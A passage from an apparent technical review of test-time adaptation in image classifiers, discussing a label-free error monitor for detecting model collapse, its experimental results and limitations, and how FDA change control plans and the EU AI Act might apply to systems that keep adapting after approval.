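$$R_k=q_k-a_k+b_k$$

The operator can measure $q_k$ without labels, but not $a_k$ or $b_k$. The method assumes that, on average over the stream, $\bar a\le a_0+\bar b$, where $a_0$ is the share of correct predictions flagged on source data. In other words, any increase in false flags must be no larger than the share of mistakes that the monitor misses. It follows that

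$$\bar R_t\ \ge\ \bar q-a_0$$

Suppose the source model has an error of 20% and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of source inputs. If the monitor flags 45% of the stream, the lower bound on the average error is 35%. With a tolerance of five points, the limit is 25%, so the alarm goes off, ignoring sampling error. But if the monitor flagged correct predictions on 25% of the stream and missed mistakes on another 2%, the true error is only 22%, which means the assumption has failed and the alarm is false.

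Adaptation can change how uncertain a model appears, so as the model changes, the monitor tests it on a labelled sample from the source distribution to set a new threshold. Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 examples. A system with this monitor is not source-free on either reading, even if its adaptation method is.

The formal guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm, but not how long a real failure may go unnoticed. In the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%, provided that the assumption held and the inputs were independent.

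The group tested Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT on four streams, with a tolerance of five points.

| Stream | Did error pass the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | No | None |
| ImageNet-C, severe Gaussian noise | Yes | Within 25 steps |
| Yearbook portraits from later years | Yes | Raised |
| Satellite images from later years | No | None |

The assumption held in most time steps for the adapted models, with small violations early in some streams. It failed throughout the severe-noise stream for the unadapted model, whose threshold stayed fixed. An operator cannot check the assumption without labels from the stream.

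A simpler monitor, which treated the model's uncertainty as its error, missed the failures on Yearbook and raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary ImageNet images.

The group also made Tent collapse by running it on mildly noisy images with a very high learning rate. Tent soon assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. This result is encouraging because the monitor relies on the uncertainty of the model that failed.

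The default monitor did not work for T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the last layer. These methods rescale the class prototypes, which at first makes the model's uncertainty nearly the same for every input. Using an input's distance from the nearest class prototype instead gave a tighter bound. The choice of monitor therefore depends on the adaptation method.

The monitor's false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover a car's camera, because consecutive video frames are not independent. Recalibrating the monitor after each batch of 64 also means running 1,000 source examples through the network, about 16 times the size of the batch. Schirmer's group suggests recalibrating less often.

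A smaller sample would reduce this burden. According to the paper, 100 examples worked nearly as well, with a slight delay when the shift grew gradually. This is surprising because the paper's formula allows about 6 points for sampling error in the source error with 1,000 examples, and 19 points with 100. Even with 1,000, once the tolerance is included, the lower bound must exceed the measured source error by about 11 points to trigger the alarm.

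The running average also reacts slowly late in a deployment. Suppose a model has an error of 20% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 80%. The average passes 25% after another 91 steps, or after another 910 if the jump comes after 10,000 steps. An operator could restart the average at each reset, but every restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

Finally, the alarm does not show whether a reset would help. It compares current error with error on source data, whereas collapse means doing worse than the unadapted model on the same inputs. In thick fog, an adapted model with 50% error would trigger the alarm even if the unadapted model's error were 80%, in which case a reset would increase the error. To choose between a reset and taking the system out of service, an operator also needs to compare the adapted model with the unadapted one on current inputs, which probably requires some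 labels.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices generally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get specified changes authorised in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives non-binding advice on such plans for devices that use AI, although federal law provides for the plans themselves.

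A plan has three parts:

1. a description of each planned change;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends the same three parts as the 2024 edition, which is the source of the details below.

The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. A manufacturer should state whether each change is automatic or manual and how often updates will happen. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes, but that they are more complex. It suggests limiting what the software may change.

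The plan may also allow changes that differ between hospitals or patients, but the manufacturer should then explain which local conditions justify a change. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition, checks the results against patient outcomes and installs the new version only at the relevant sites. The manufacturer needs no new authorisation because it followed the plan. It would probably need new authorisation if it had to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

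Each change has to pass tests with criteria fixed in advance, on data kept separate from training. A manufacturer that cannot resolve a failure must not introduce the change. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will monitor the device, whether it can return to an earlier version and how users will see which version produced an output.

These requirements suit the hospital that adapts once and then checks the frozen model. They are much harder to meet for a model that changes after every batch, because nobody can collect labels and test each version before it makes its next prediction. A manufacturer would have to test the update procedure on many realistic streams and argue that the results cover the versions the procedure will produce. Those streams would have to be long, as the evidence on collapse shows.

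Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for systems classed as high-risk that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence inputs for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Pseudo-labelling creates a loop of this general kind, since the model's outputs become targets for its later training.

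Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change to the system and its performance does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

Neither provision is written in terms of reset policies. The table is an interpretation of how they and the FDA's advice might apply.

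| Policy | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act, if high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after every input | Probably unnecessary for the adaptation itself, because the authorised procedure stays the same | Probably outside the provisions on continued learning, because nothing carries over |
| Adapt once, then freeze | A good fit for a site-specific change that the manufacturer tests first | The exception could apply if the provider documented the change and its expected performance |
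| Reset at intervals or when a detector fires | An automatic change, with the reset as one possible boundary | Continued learning between resets, so both provisions plausibly apply |
| Never reset | An automatic change that is difficult to test in advance | Both provisions plausibly apply, and future performance is hard to determine in advance |

The first row applies only if the reset is complete. If a device restores its weights but keeps its running normalisation statistics, earlier patients can still affect later ones, and the device belongs in one of the lower rows. For the third row, scheduled resets would not be enough. They limit how long an error can last, but a model can still collapse between resets, so a manufacturer would also need evidence about the worst performance within each interval.
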